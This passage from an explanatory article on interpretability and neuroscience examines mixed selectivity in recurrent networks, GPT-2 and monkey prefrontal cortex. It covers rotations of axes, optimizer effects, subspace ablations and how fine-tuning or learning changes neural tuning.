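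The theorem depends on the units' nonlinear function and does not hold for the summed inputs before that function. Work by Fanthomme and Monasson (2020) shows why this matters. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, they trained networks to keep several running totals at once, one for each input signal, with older inputs gradually fading. If the units are linear and there are two totals y1 and y2, the activity of unit i is

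h_i = p_i·y1 + q_i·y2

where p_i and q_i depend on the connections. The unit is pure only if one of these numbers is exactly zero. The input and output weights in these networks were random, so an exact zero would be a coincidence. Solutions with mixed units therefore vastly outnumber solutions with pure ones, even though the activity has only two dimensions. The mixing is linear and has no special purpose: each output depends on one total, so the task requires no interaction.

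In a trained network with rectifiers and a single total, by contrast, almost all units were active either only when the total was positive or only when it was negative. The activity then follows two directions, one for each sign, and there are two types of unit, as Langdon and Engel's theorem predicts.

Fanthomme and Monasson found that when a network tracked several totals, its units' summed inputs had only as many dimensions as there were totals. But each unit rectifies its own mixture of the totals, and each new mixture generally adds a dimension to the activity. Two variables can therefore produce high-dimensional activity and many units with different mixtures, so the number of task variables alone does not determine whether units will specialize.

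### What carries over to a transformer

Task variance and regression axes require only activity and labels, so researchers can calculate them for GPT-2 at a chosen token and layer. Mechanisms found in recurrent networks are harder to transfer, because a transformer processes a trial differently.

In a recurrent network, time steps can stand for moments in an experiment. The evidence is noisy, so the network has to accumulate it over many steps. Lin's prompts state each number once and exactly, so the model has nothing to accumulate and doesn't need a line of fixed points. Tokens also don't measure time, so a number with three tokens lasts no longer than a number with one. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023) made a more even comparison in *Decoding the Enigma* by training recurrent networks and transformers on the same ten working-memory tasks. Both received one image per time step, and the transformer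 also received a learned code for the step's position. The recurrent networks matched human behavior more closely.

Recurrent networks and transformers differ even more in memory. A recurrent network must keep the context in its activity throughout the delay or the information is lost, whereas a transformer can retrieve the cue from an earlier token. If context could not be decoded from GPT-2's hidden state during "A delay occurs", the model could therefore still retrieve it later.

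Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of retrieval in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*. They trained a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input item contained a symbol, one of two memory slots, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The model had to output whether the symbol matched the one already in that slot.

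Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token so far, and takes more information from tokens whose keys match more closely. The trained model used the keys to mark which items to remember and the queries to select the slot. In the second layer, items marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and items marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers replaced only an item's keys with those from a version marked "ignore", attention moved away from the item in every case.

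GPT-2 could solve the motion-or-color task in a similar way, by attending to the numbers for the cued feature. This would be early selection, which Mante and colleagues found evidence against for motion in the prefrontal cortex. The irrelevant evidence would then be weak or absent in the hidden state of the last token, "choose". Decoding motion sign from that state, using only color-context trials, would test this. High accuracy would show that irrelevant motion information had reached the token, as it reached the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

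Noise affects how well units in recurrent networks can be compared with units in GPT-2. Mante and colleagues trained their main network on noisy inputs, and the networks in the 2019 paper had noise in both their inputs and their units. A difference between conditions therefore had to be large enough to stand out from the noise. GPT-2 normally has no such noise, so a decoder can use a difference in one unit that would be far too small to matter in a noisy network.

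The results on activation functions suggest that specialized units are more likely among GPT-2's MLP neurons than among the coordinates of its hidden state. MLP neurons are more like the recurrent units that formed clusters, because their activation function has no upper limit and barely goes below zero. Hidden-state coordinates can be negative, and as explained earlier, there is little reason to expect task variables to line up with single coordinates. This prediction is only an extrapolation from recurrent networks.

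Most of the recurrent networks also started from random weights and learned only laboratory tasks, whereas GPT-2's units already helped predict ordinary text before fine-tuning. The recurrent networks that learned tasks in sequence are more like fine-tuned GPT-2, and they had more mixed units than networks that learned all the tasks at once. But their training explicitly protected old connections, while ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite them.

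## Would the mixing disappear if the same activity were described along other axes?

Some of the mixing would disappear. Each unit is one axis of activity space, but any other set of axes would describe the same activity just as completely. Rotating the axes can turn pure units into linear mixed ones, or the other way around, so the number of mixed units partly depends on the choice of axes. A rotation can also move interactions between task variables from one unit to another, but it can't remove them from the population.

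### Rotating two pure units

Let m be motion sign and k color sign, each 1 for right and −1 for left. One unit's activity is m and another's is k, so both are pure. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives two new units:

u1 = (m − k) / √2, u2 = (m + k) / √2

| Motion | Color | Original units | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | −1, −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Left | Right | −1, 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
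| Right | Left | 1, −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1, 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

With the best cutoff, each original unit predicts its own variable with 100% accuracy and the other with 50%. Each new unit predicts either variable with 75% accuracy, so decoding would now find that both new units are mixed.

A linear readout loses nothing, because the sum u1 + u2 depends only on motion and the difference u2 − u1 only on color. The same holds for any number of units. If a readout has weights w and the activity is h, rotating both by R leaves the weighted sum unchanged:

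(R·w) · (R·h) = w · h

The rotated population therefore supports the same classifications and has the same participation ratio as before, but the number of mixed units and each unit's fractional task variance can change.

A rotation can't always undo linear mixing, because it preserves angles. Suppose context adds (1, 0) to the activity of two units and rightward motion adds (1, 1). These effects are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put each on its own axis. A general linear map can also stretch and shear the space, so it can separate them by subtracting the second unit's activity from the first.

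### What a rotation cannot change

For a whole population, the interaction is a vector I with one entry per unit. It is calculated by adding and subtracting the activities in four conditions, so a linear map Q turns it into Q·I. A linear map therefore can't create an interaction where there was none, and a reversible one can't remove an existing interaction. A rotation also preserves the length of I.

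What does change is how the interaction is distributed. Let c be 1 in the motion context and −1 in the color context, and take a pure motion unit, m, and a crossing unit, c·m. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they become

(m − cm) / √2 and (m + cm) / √2

The left unit now follows motion only in the color context, and the right unit follows it only in the motion context. The interactions have changed from 0 and 4 to −2.83 and 2.83, but their squares still add up to 16. The fractional task variance has changed from 0 for both units to −1 and 1, so the same activity can look like that of two generalists or two specialists.

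Changing the axes could not remove the interaction between context and motion sign from GPT-2's final hidden state. As shown earlier, correct answers in the conflict conditions require this interaction, so at least one unit will show it whichever axes are used. A rotation could collect the whole choice signal in one unit, but that unit would still have the interaction.

### Are the coordinates of the hidden state special?

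Attention heads and MLPs read the hidden state through weight matrices and add their results back to it through others. If someone rotated the hidden state and adjusted these matrices to match, the model's predictions would stay almost the same. The architecture therefore does little to favor representing context in one coordinate over a mixture of hundreds. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes the hidden state as having no preferred rotation before training, but notes that training makes some coordinates statistically different from the rest.

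Layer normalization is one part of the architecture that depends on the coordinates. Besides dividing the coordinates by their overall spread, it subtracts their average and multiplies each by a learned gain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured this dependence in networks the size of the smallest GPT-2. When the coordinates were reordered and some of their signs flipped, a separate correction for each coordinate could undo almost all of the change, leaving a relative error of 0.05. After a random rotation that mixed all the coordinates, the error was 0.34. The gains are a weak reason to treat coordinates as meaningful, though, because one can merge them into the next weight matrix without changing the model's output.

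The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, can also favor certain axes. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. On the first step, this makes all weights with a nonzero gradient change by about the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 3), Adam moves them along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

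Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed this with transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which does not affect the model's output. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, which by the end of training had produced a 56% difference in the matrices that determine where the heads attend. This is only indirect evidence about the hidden state, because the rotations were inside attention heads.

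More direct evidence comes from outliers, which are coordinates with much larger values than the rest. According to earlier studies summarized in *S2D* (2026), training with Adam produces much stronger outliers than ordinary gradient descent does. The outliers also disappeared, with no loss of performance, when researchers rotated the axes used in training. Adam is probably not the only cause. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) links outliers to normalization and describes models that were still trained with Adam but had much smaller activations after changes to the architecture.

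Outlier coordinates account for a moderate share of the hidden state's variation. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five about 19%. Their role may have little to do with representing variables. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026), deleting the dominant coordinate from the input to attention in a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing the coordinate with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89, so the network's predictions depended far more on the coordinate's typical value than on its changes from token to token.

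An outlier coordinate can still affect a search for mixed units. If its value differs between the motion and color contexts, the overall spread does too, and normalization rescales all the other coordinates differently in each context. Units that were pure before normalization would then show the small interactions described earlier.

Hidden-state coordinates are therefore not completely arbitrary, which fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that they match linguistic features better than random axes do. But this evidence gives no reason to expect a variable such as context to have its own coordinate.

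### MLP neurons and brain cells

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. If two neurons have the values (1, −1), a rectifier turns them into (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). An MLP with rotated neurons would generally compute a different function, even if the surrounding weights were adjusted to match.

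Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately may encourage independent features to occupy separate neurons. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) discuss this "privileged basis" hypothesis in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They also give counterexamples, including a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that responded to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

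The axes of brain activity are meaningful for a similar reason. A cell's firing rate depends nonlinearly on its input and can't be negative, and other cells receive its spikes rather than a rotated combination of many cells' activity. Saha and colleagues add that specialized neurons would need less wiring, since a circuit that uses one function would have to connect only to the neurons for it. Mixing in a brain cell or an MLP neuron is therefore a property of a component that takes part in the computation, whereas mixing in a hidden-state coordinate may occur only because the relevant directions are not aligned with the coordinates.

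### One choice signal in hundreds of coordinates

In GPT-2's last layer, the direction that separates "left" from "right" has a clear meaning. If h1 to h768 are the coordinates and d1 to d768 the differences between the unembedding weights for "right" and "left", then

score(right) − score(left) = d1·h1 + d2·h2 + … + d768·h768

GPT-2 scores 50,257 tokens using only 768 coordinates, so most words can't each have their own coordinate, and the weights for "left" and "right" are likely to differ in many coordinates. A shift of the hidden state of a given length changes the difference between the two words' scores most when each coordinate moves in proportion to the difference between their weights in that coordinate. Fine-tuning therefore tends to spread the choice over all the coordinates in which the weights differ.

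Suppose that choice shifts the hidden state by 28 in one of two opposite directions, and that the shift is spread equally across all 768 coordinates. Each coordinate then moves up or down by 28/√768, or about 1. If everything else adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate, any single coordinate identifies the choice with 84% accuracy. A researcher decoding one unit at a time would find 768 units that carry choice, even though the network has a single choice signal. Any of these units that also carried context would count as mixed.

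*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* argues that such directions are better reference axes than coordinates. In every model it covers, the geometry of the hidden states was organized around the direction for the token the model was about to predict.

### Computing away from the answer

Oskin examined where in the network the hidden state starts to point toward the predicted token. The experiments used nine models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, trained from scratch on web text with different random seeds. The measurements come from the five that became usable. For each update by attention or an MLP, Oskin calculated the scores it would produce on its own and the angle between those scores and the model's final scores. An update at 90 degrees contributes nothing in the direction of the prediction.

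Attention updates stayed between 75 and 96 degrees in every layer. MLP updates were near 85 degrees for most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. The final prediction became the top choice and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average. For 39% of tokens, this happened only in the last layer.

Most of the change between layers 8 and 11 was new content rather than earlier content rotated toward the answer. The best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the hidden state grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation can't do. The last few MLPs contributed nearly all of the answer.

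Oskin proposes that this arrangement protects predictions when attention averages information from many tokens. If that information lay along the directions used for prediction, averaging would blur together the predictions for different tokens. Oskin tested this by rotating the information carried by attention 10 degrees toward those directions. Prediction error rose 64 times as much as it did after a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated information, without averaging, the ratio was only 1.05. The averaging therefore causes the damage, although Oskin acknowledges that the arrangement's protective role is an inference from this result.

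If fine-tuned GPT-2 works similarly, context and evidence will be mostly absent from the "left" versus "right" direction until the last few layers. Lin's last-layer units would then combine a late choice signal with what remains of the context and evidence signals.

Oskin also aligned two of the models by the weights they used to score tokens, then compared their directions for the same concepts. These were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as unrelated directions (91.4 degrees). The coordinates that carry a concept thus seem to depend largely on the random seed. The comparison does not show how many coordinates each concept occupies, because a concept could occupy a single coordinate in both models, but a different one in each.

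Researchers can choose the axes before training. Oskin drew a random set of axes and added a penalty that pushed activity in the first half of the network to be uncorrelated along them. Seven of eight networks trained successfully and adopted the chosen axes. Their perplexity was 19.5, compared with 19.1 for ordinary models, and they did about as well on language benchmarks. At this scale, at least, a model can use very different axes for its intermediate computations and predict text almost equally well.

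### Where the mixing comes from

A unit can mix variables because the axes are rotated, because features are in superposition, or because the network's computation requires a combination of variables. These causes can occur together, but we would expect different results from each.

If the mixing comes only from rotated axes, the variables affect the activity in directions at right angles to each other, and their effects do not interact. A single rotation fitted on some trials should then separate all the variables, so that each unit responds to at most one of them, and this separation should hold on held-out trials.

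Superposition is harder to establish, because two variables can have overlapping directions even in a space with hundreds of unused dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that the stronger evidence is a decoder that can recover more features than there are dimensions. Their simplest example stores two features, each 0 or 1, in one unit whose activity is the first minus the second. A decoder with a rectifier recovers both correctly unless both are present, which almost never happens if each is rare. A linear decoder can explain at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

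The example also suggests that superposition is unlikely to explain mixing between motion and color. Every prompt contains both kinds of evidence, so they would interfere on every trial. Motion evidence is more likely to overlap with an unrelated feature of ordinary text. A researcher could test for this by adding that feature to the prompts and checking whether the decoded motion evidence shifts.

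If a task requires interactions between variables, mixing that serves the computation must include them, but finding interactions does not prove that the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result in which an MLP with suitable random weights contains a readable signal for every pair of inputs that are active together, even though it was not trained to produce these signals and does not need to use them.

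Removing the interactions would be a better test. Without its two interaction terms, the earlier equation for the correct choice reduces to ½m + ½k, which equals the correct choice when motion and color agree and is zero when they conflict. If the network relies on these interactions, removing them should reduce accuracy to chance in the four conflict conditions and leave it unchanged in the other four. If the network doesn't rely on them, accuracy should hardly change in any condition.

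Mixing can also be accidental. Shi and colleagues discuss networks in which several features ended up on the same neuron because of the random starting weights, even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Noise or a penalty that favors sparse activity can then keep the features together. If mixing is accidental in this way, there should be no more features than neurons, and a network that started with the features on separate neurons should perform just as well.

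### Separating tasks in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues tested how far a change of axes can separate two functions of a network. They divided its activity into one part for task A, one for task B and a remainder, and compared three ways of doing this: into groups of whole units, into subspaces found by a rotation, and into subspaces found by a general linear map with a limit on how unevenly it can stretch the space. They trained the maps so that a linear readout could perform each task from its own part.

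They then switched off one part at every time step while the network performed the tasks. The goal was a double dissociation, a concept from research on brain damage: loss of one part impairs task A and spares task B, and loss of the other does the reverse. Their score is

score = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

with negative values set to zero. Subtracting the larger unintended drop means that an ablation can't score well by damaging everything.

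The networks had 256 units and learned 11 tasks. For the main comparison, the researchers chose two tasks with little in common. In one, the network had to respond opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli.

| Division of activity | Tanh networks | Softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| General linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

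The two tasks used largely different units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks, where even a search for the best grouping of whole units scored only 0.08. The tanh networks still kept much of the two computations separate, but along directions that did not align with individual units, so a survey of single units would have missed that separation.

Rotating the axes was not enough to separate the variables in the motion-or-color task. Saha and colleagues trained 10 tanh networks on it and tried subspaces of 2 to 50 dimensions. Subspaces made of whole units and subspaces found by rotation both scored close to zero at every size. A general linear map scored 0.277 with 15 dimensions for each kind of evidence, so the parts of the activity needed for motion and color were separable but probably not at right angles.

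The researchers' ablation results show what a score of this size means:

| Part switched off | Motion accuracy | Color accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the larger unintended drop is 3.6. The score is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended one, or 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Accuracy starts at about 87% and guessing gives 50%, so a perfect score of 1 is impossible here, and the highest score without pushing accuracy below chance is about 0.37. The networks reached three quarters of that. But the remainder also mattered to both judgments, so the separation was incomplete.

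These networks also show that a variable can be decoded from a direction the network does not depend on. Single directions found by regression explained about 77% of the variance in motion and 76% in color, and were nearly at right angles to each other. Yet removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Other directions in the network carried enough information for the task.

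A flexible map might create a separation that is not there, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion-or-color networks, learned maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled motion and color labels scored 0.010. Scores were also low for task pairs on which the method should fail: the best score for any general linear map was 0.052 when one task was the same as the other plus a delay, and 0.048 for a comparison task and a version with a context cue.

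None of this removes the interactions. The maps separate what the network needs for motion judgments from what it needs for color judgments, but each subspace can contain several directions, including ones that represent interactions with context. A subspace can serve one judgment even if the units that contribute to it have nonlinear mixed selectivity.

### Separating grammar from meaning in language models

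Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to three language models, including Pythia 410M and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence and looked for one subspace for syntax and another for meaning. They trained the subspaces on pairs of sentences that shared either their meaning or their grammatical structure, so that each subspace placed its matching sentences close together.

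The test used retrieval. For each of 627 new sentences, the researchers looked for its nearest neighbors in both subspaces and checked whether these shared its syntax or its meaning. The syntax score is

(success in syntax subspace − success in meaning subspace) / success in syntax subspace

where success means finding a sentence with the same structure. It is 0 if both subspaces do equally well and 1 if only the syntax subspace succeeds. The score for meaning works the same way with the subspaces exchanged. With one nearest neighbor, the results were:

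| Division of activity | Pythia 410M, syntax | Pythia 410M, meaning | GPT-2 XL, syntax | GPT-2 XL, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| General linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

No selection of coordinates separated syntax from meaning well, and in GPT-2 XL none separated them at all. Rotating the axes separated them much better in both models. Much of the mixing in single coordinates therefore came from the choice of axes, as one would expect for hidden states.

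This is weaker evidence than the ablations in recurrent networks. Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues did not test whether removing the syntax subspace would impair the model's grammar but leave its handling of meaning intact. They also note that paraphrases often share words, which makes sentences with the same meaning easier to match. The result for syntax is more convincing, because sentences with the same structure shared few words.

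Nobody appears to have run either test on GPT-2 fine-tuned for the motion-or-color task. The results from recurrent networks suggest trying both a rotation and a general linear map, then switching off the resulting subspaces while the model chooses between "left" and "right".

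## Does learning a task create mixed selectivity, or is it there beforehand?

Much of the mixed selectivity is probably there before a network learns the task. Randomly connected networks already contain mixed units, and GPT-2 has learned to predict ordinary text before anyone trains it on motion and color. Learning the task could still make units mix variables that they did not mix before, make existing mixtures easier to read, or replace mixtures with tuning for whatever the task requires.

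### What each possibility predicts

The four conflict conditions of the motion-or-color task are enough to tell these possibilities apart. With context (c) and motion sign (m) coded as 1 and −1 as before, the correct choice is c·m, because the color always favors the opposite side. A unit's average activity is

r = b0 + b1·c + b2·m + b3·c·m

The table shows made-up units before and after learning:

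| What learning does | b1, b2, b3 before | b1, b2, b3 after | Interaction's share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates mixing | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | rises from 0 to 1/3 |
| Makes mixing easier to read | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | stays at 1/3 |
| Replaces mixing | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | rises from 1/3 to 1 |

The network's accuracy can improve in all three cases, so behavior does not distinguish them. If learning only makes mixing easier to read out, the unit stays the same and the weights applied to its output change. A new decoder trained on the original network's activity would already find the correct choice. If learning replaces mixing, the unit carries only the choice, so context and motion sign can no longer be decoded from it.

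The interaction's share rises both when learning creates mixing and when it replaces it, so a researcher needs all three coefficients.

Fine-tuning keeps the same units, so researchers can follow each one through training. Lin plotted decoding accuracies for a few example units before and after fine-tuning, but readers cannot work out the three coefficients from these accuracies.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

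Early studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model can already do. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work. It reports that Jain and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning reweights existing components, that Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that it enhances existing circuits, and that other studies found most changes in the upper layers. But Minder and colleagues consider the evidence for this general view inconclusive, because much of it came from small models or single circuits.

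Their own study compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder, which describes the hidden states of both models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the direction in the base model has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed new in the fine-tuned model, but most were also present in the base model's activity. One cause was a penalty in the crosscoder's training, which can shrink a feature's weak base-model direction to zero even though the base model contains the feature. Similarly, a unit could look newly mixed if fine-tuning doubled an interaction that was already present but too weak to pass a significance test.

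Training the crosscoder with a different method revealed more features that were truly specific to the chat model, and some of these affected its behavior. Minder and colleagues added the top half of the 3,176 most chat-specific features to the base model's activity, then passed the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few tokens of a reply, this removed 50% of the difference in predictions caused by using the base model's activity. Adding the bottom half removed only 6%. But the method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, so it does not settle whether fine-tuning creates mixtures or reuses them.

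About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Lin's prompts also have a fixed format, and learning that format could change many units in ways unrelated to the decision. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-2 on the same prompts with random answers would show how much of the change comes from the format.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples each and the last only 50. He measured how far the hidden states moved using the cosine similarity between the states before and after training, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

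He also passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. This autoencoder had learned its features from the original model and stayed fixed. For the logical inference task, where the changes were largest, the results after training were:

| Layer (of 26) | Cosine of hidden states | Cosine of sparse features |
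|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The hidden states may have changed more than a cosine of 0.96 suggests. That cosine corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. A large component that all prompts share can also keep the cosine high. For example, if (10, 1, 0) becomes (10, 0, 1), the cosine is still 0.99, even though the part that might distinguish conditions has moved to a different coordinate.

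The sparse features may in turn exaggerate the change, because each feature is active only above a threshold and a small movement of the hidden state can switch it on or off. Both columns show that later layers change more, but it is hard to judge from either one how much they change.

At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task. If such a direction is spread over many coordinates, moving along it changes the activity of many units at once. Counting the altered units could then make one change look like hundreds of separate ones.

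Two studies counted MLP neurons specialized for particular languages before and after training. *PolyFact* (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B to recall facts consistently across languages. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples barely changed the distribution of language-specific neurons, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, shifted it markedly toward English. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that fine-tuning for translation mainly strengthened the encoding of input words in Indian languages and did not increase specialization throughout the network.

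Both studies measured how unevenly a neuron's activity is spread across languages. If a neuron is active on 20% of tokens in one language and 10% in another, doubling both rates leaves this measure unchanged. The results therefore suggest that ordinary fine-tuning largely preserves what neurons are tuned to, but they do not rule out changes in how strongly neurons respond. Neither study tested for interactions between variables.

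The same is true of the other before-and-after comparisons, so the evidence from language models is indirect. It favors the view that fine-tuning reuses existing mixtures. Zeng and Wang's finding that context could be decoded from GPT-2 before fine-tuning also favors this view.

### Lazy and rich learning

Theorists distinguish two regimes of learning, lazy and rich. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) defines the lazy regime as one in which the network's internal activity changes by a vanishingly small amount. In the rich regime, training reshapes that activity to fit the task.

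A network can learn without much change in its activity because many tiny changes add up. Suppose the difference between GPT-2's scores for "right" and "left" is a sum over 768 coordinates with weights of 1 or −1. If fine-tuning moves each coordinate by only 0.01 in the helpful direction, a researcher looking at single units would see almost no change, but the difference between the scores would change by 7.68, which multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2,000.

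More formally, let θ0 be the weights before training, θ the weights afterwards, and f(x) the output for an input x. In the lazy regime,

f(x) after ≈ f(x) before + g(x)·(θ − θ0)

where g(x) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start of training. Since g(x) stays fixed, the network behaves as if it were learning only a linear readout from a fixed set of features.

A linear readout cannot create the interaction that exclusive-or requires, so in lazy learning the fixed features must already contain it. This makes such tasks harder to learn. In the study of equality reasoning, networks were trained to judge whether two symbols were the same or different, a task with the same structure as exclusive-or. The lazier the networks were, the more training data they needed.

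Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the readout weights all influence whether a network is in the lazy or the rich regime. They trained image classifiers with different settings of a scale factor that moves a network between the regimes, and accuracy improved in both. They also argue that this division is too coarse, because networks in the rich regime can change in several ways, some of them harmful, such as forgetting earlier tasks.

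Fine-tuning adds the complication that the network starts with features from earlier training. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyzed this mathematically in a very simple network, where each input feature has its own path to the output. Among all the solutions that fit the new task, training selects the one with the lowest total cost. For a small weight z on feature d, their formula gives a cost of about z²/(2·s_d), where

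s_d = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_d/c)²)) + γ²

Here β_d is the weight of the feature after pretraining, c is the overall size of the initial weights, λ is the balance between the two layers, and γ is the starting size of the new readout weights. With c = 1, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature that pretraining did not use has s_d = 4. A feature with a pretraining weight of 2.83 has s_d = 8, so the penalty for using it is half as large.

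Anguita and colleagues found a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones. For example, a large γ makes s_d nearly the same for every feature, so pretraining stops mattering. But smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network both reuse old features and refine them. They also saw effects of these settings in image classifiers and small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

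Small-step fine-tuning of a language model resembles lazy learning more than rich learning, but only loosely. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that transformers fine-tuned with prompts can be in the lazy regime under certain conditions. It also adds a penalty to keep fine-tuning close to that regime, which would be unnecessary if fine-tuning stayed there automatically. In Chopra's results, the 9% change at layer 7 fits lazy learning much better than the 28% change at layer 22.

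If GPT-2 follows this pattern, most units that mixed context and motion sign before fine-tuning will still do so afterwards, especially in early layers. Lin analyzed the last layer, where a larger change is likely. To test directly whether the interaction existed before fine-tuning, one could train a linear readout on the original model's hidden states at the word "choose", using only conflict trials. If the readout identified the correct choice in all four conditions on held-out trials, the interaction was already there.

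### Monkeys learning an exclusive-or rule

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in two macaques from the first day they saw a new task. In each trial a blue or green circle appeared, followed by a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen. As they learned the rule, they looked away early more often on trials without a reward.

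The researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided the sessions into four stages of learning. For each neuron, they fitted the same kind of equation as above, with color, shape and their product as the variables. They compared the coefficients with those predicted by two models. In the random model, each neuron has independent random coefficients for all three variables. In the minimal model, neurons respond only to the product, the only variable that predicts the reward.

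At the start, the coefficients resembled the random model, and decoders could read color, shape and the exclusive-or from the population. By the last stage, the coefficients had moved toward the minimal model. Decoding had become less accurate for color, shape and the width of the shapes, though not for the exclusive-or. Width never mattered for the reward.

Dimensionality also fell. Two colors, two shapes and two widths make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Decoders for these splits became less accurate on average. The strongest pattern in the population's activity explained 47% of the variance between conditions in the first stage and 58% in the last.

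Noise could explain part of the early resemblance to the random model, because it affects all three coefficients about equally. But decoders could recover all three variables at this stage, so the early mixing was at least partly real.

It is less clear that the mixing was there before any learning. The first stage pooled five sessions from one monkey and three from the other, so the monkeys could already have learned something. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* made a stricter comparison by also imaging mice that ran through the same maze and saw the same cues but never learned the decision task. It concluded that mixed-selectivity cells emerged through learning. The mouse recordings came from the back of the cortex, where mixing may arise differently.

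In the monkeys, the exclusive-or also predicted the juice reward, so the signal that survived learning could have represented the expected reward instead of the rule. The second experiment addressed this by adding two new colors, pink and khaki, which followed the same rule as blue and green. One of the new colors, like blue, meant that a square predicted reward. The researchers called this role the color's context and analyzed 356 neurons before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward.

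The variables were now context, color pair (old or new) and their product, but only context mattered for the task. At first, many neurons distinguished the new pair from the old one, which the researchers interpret as a response to novelty. The coefficients next resembled those of the random model, then shifted toward a pattern in which neurons responded mainly to context. The color pair and the product became harder to decode, while context remained equally decodable.

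The monkeys' neurons also came to use the same code for both pairs. In the first stage, a neuron's preference for context in the old pair did not predict its preference in the new one (the correlation was −0.15 and not significant). By the last stage the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair worked on the other.

The interaction between color and shape survived learning in the first experiment because the reward depended on it, while the interaction between context and color pair faded in the second because nothing depended on it. Learning therefore did not favor or discourage interactions in general. This fits the idea that task-specific tuning replaces mixtures. However, the researchers moved the electrodes before every session to record new cells, so the results show how the population changed but not whether any individual neuron lost its mixed selectivity.

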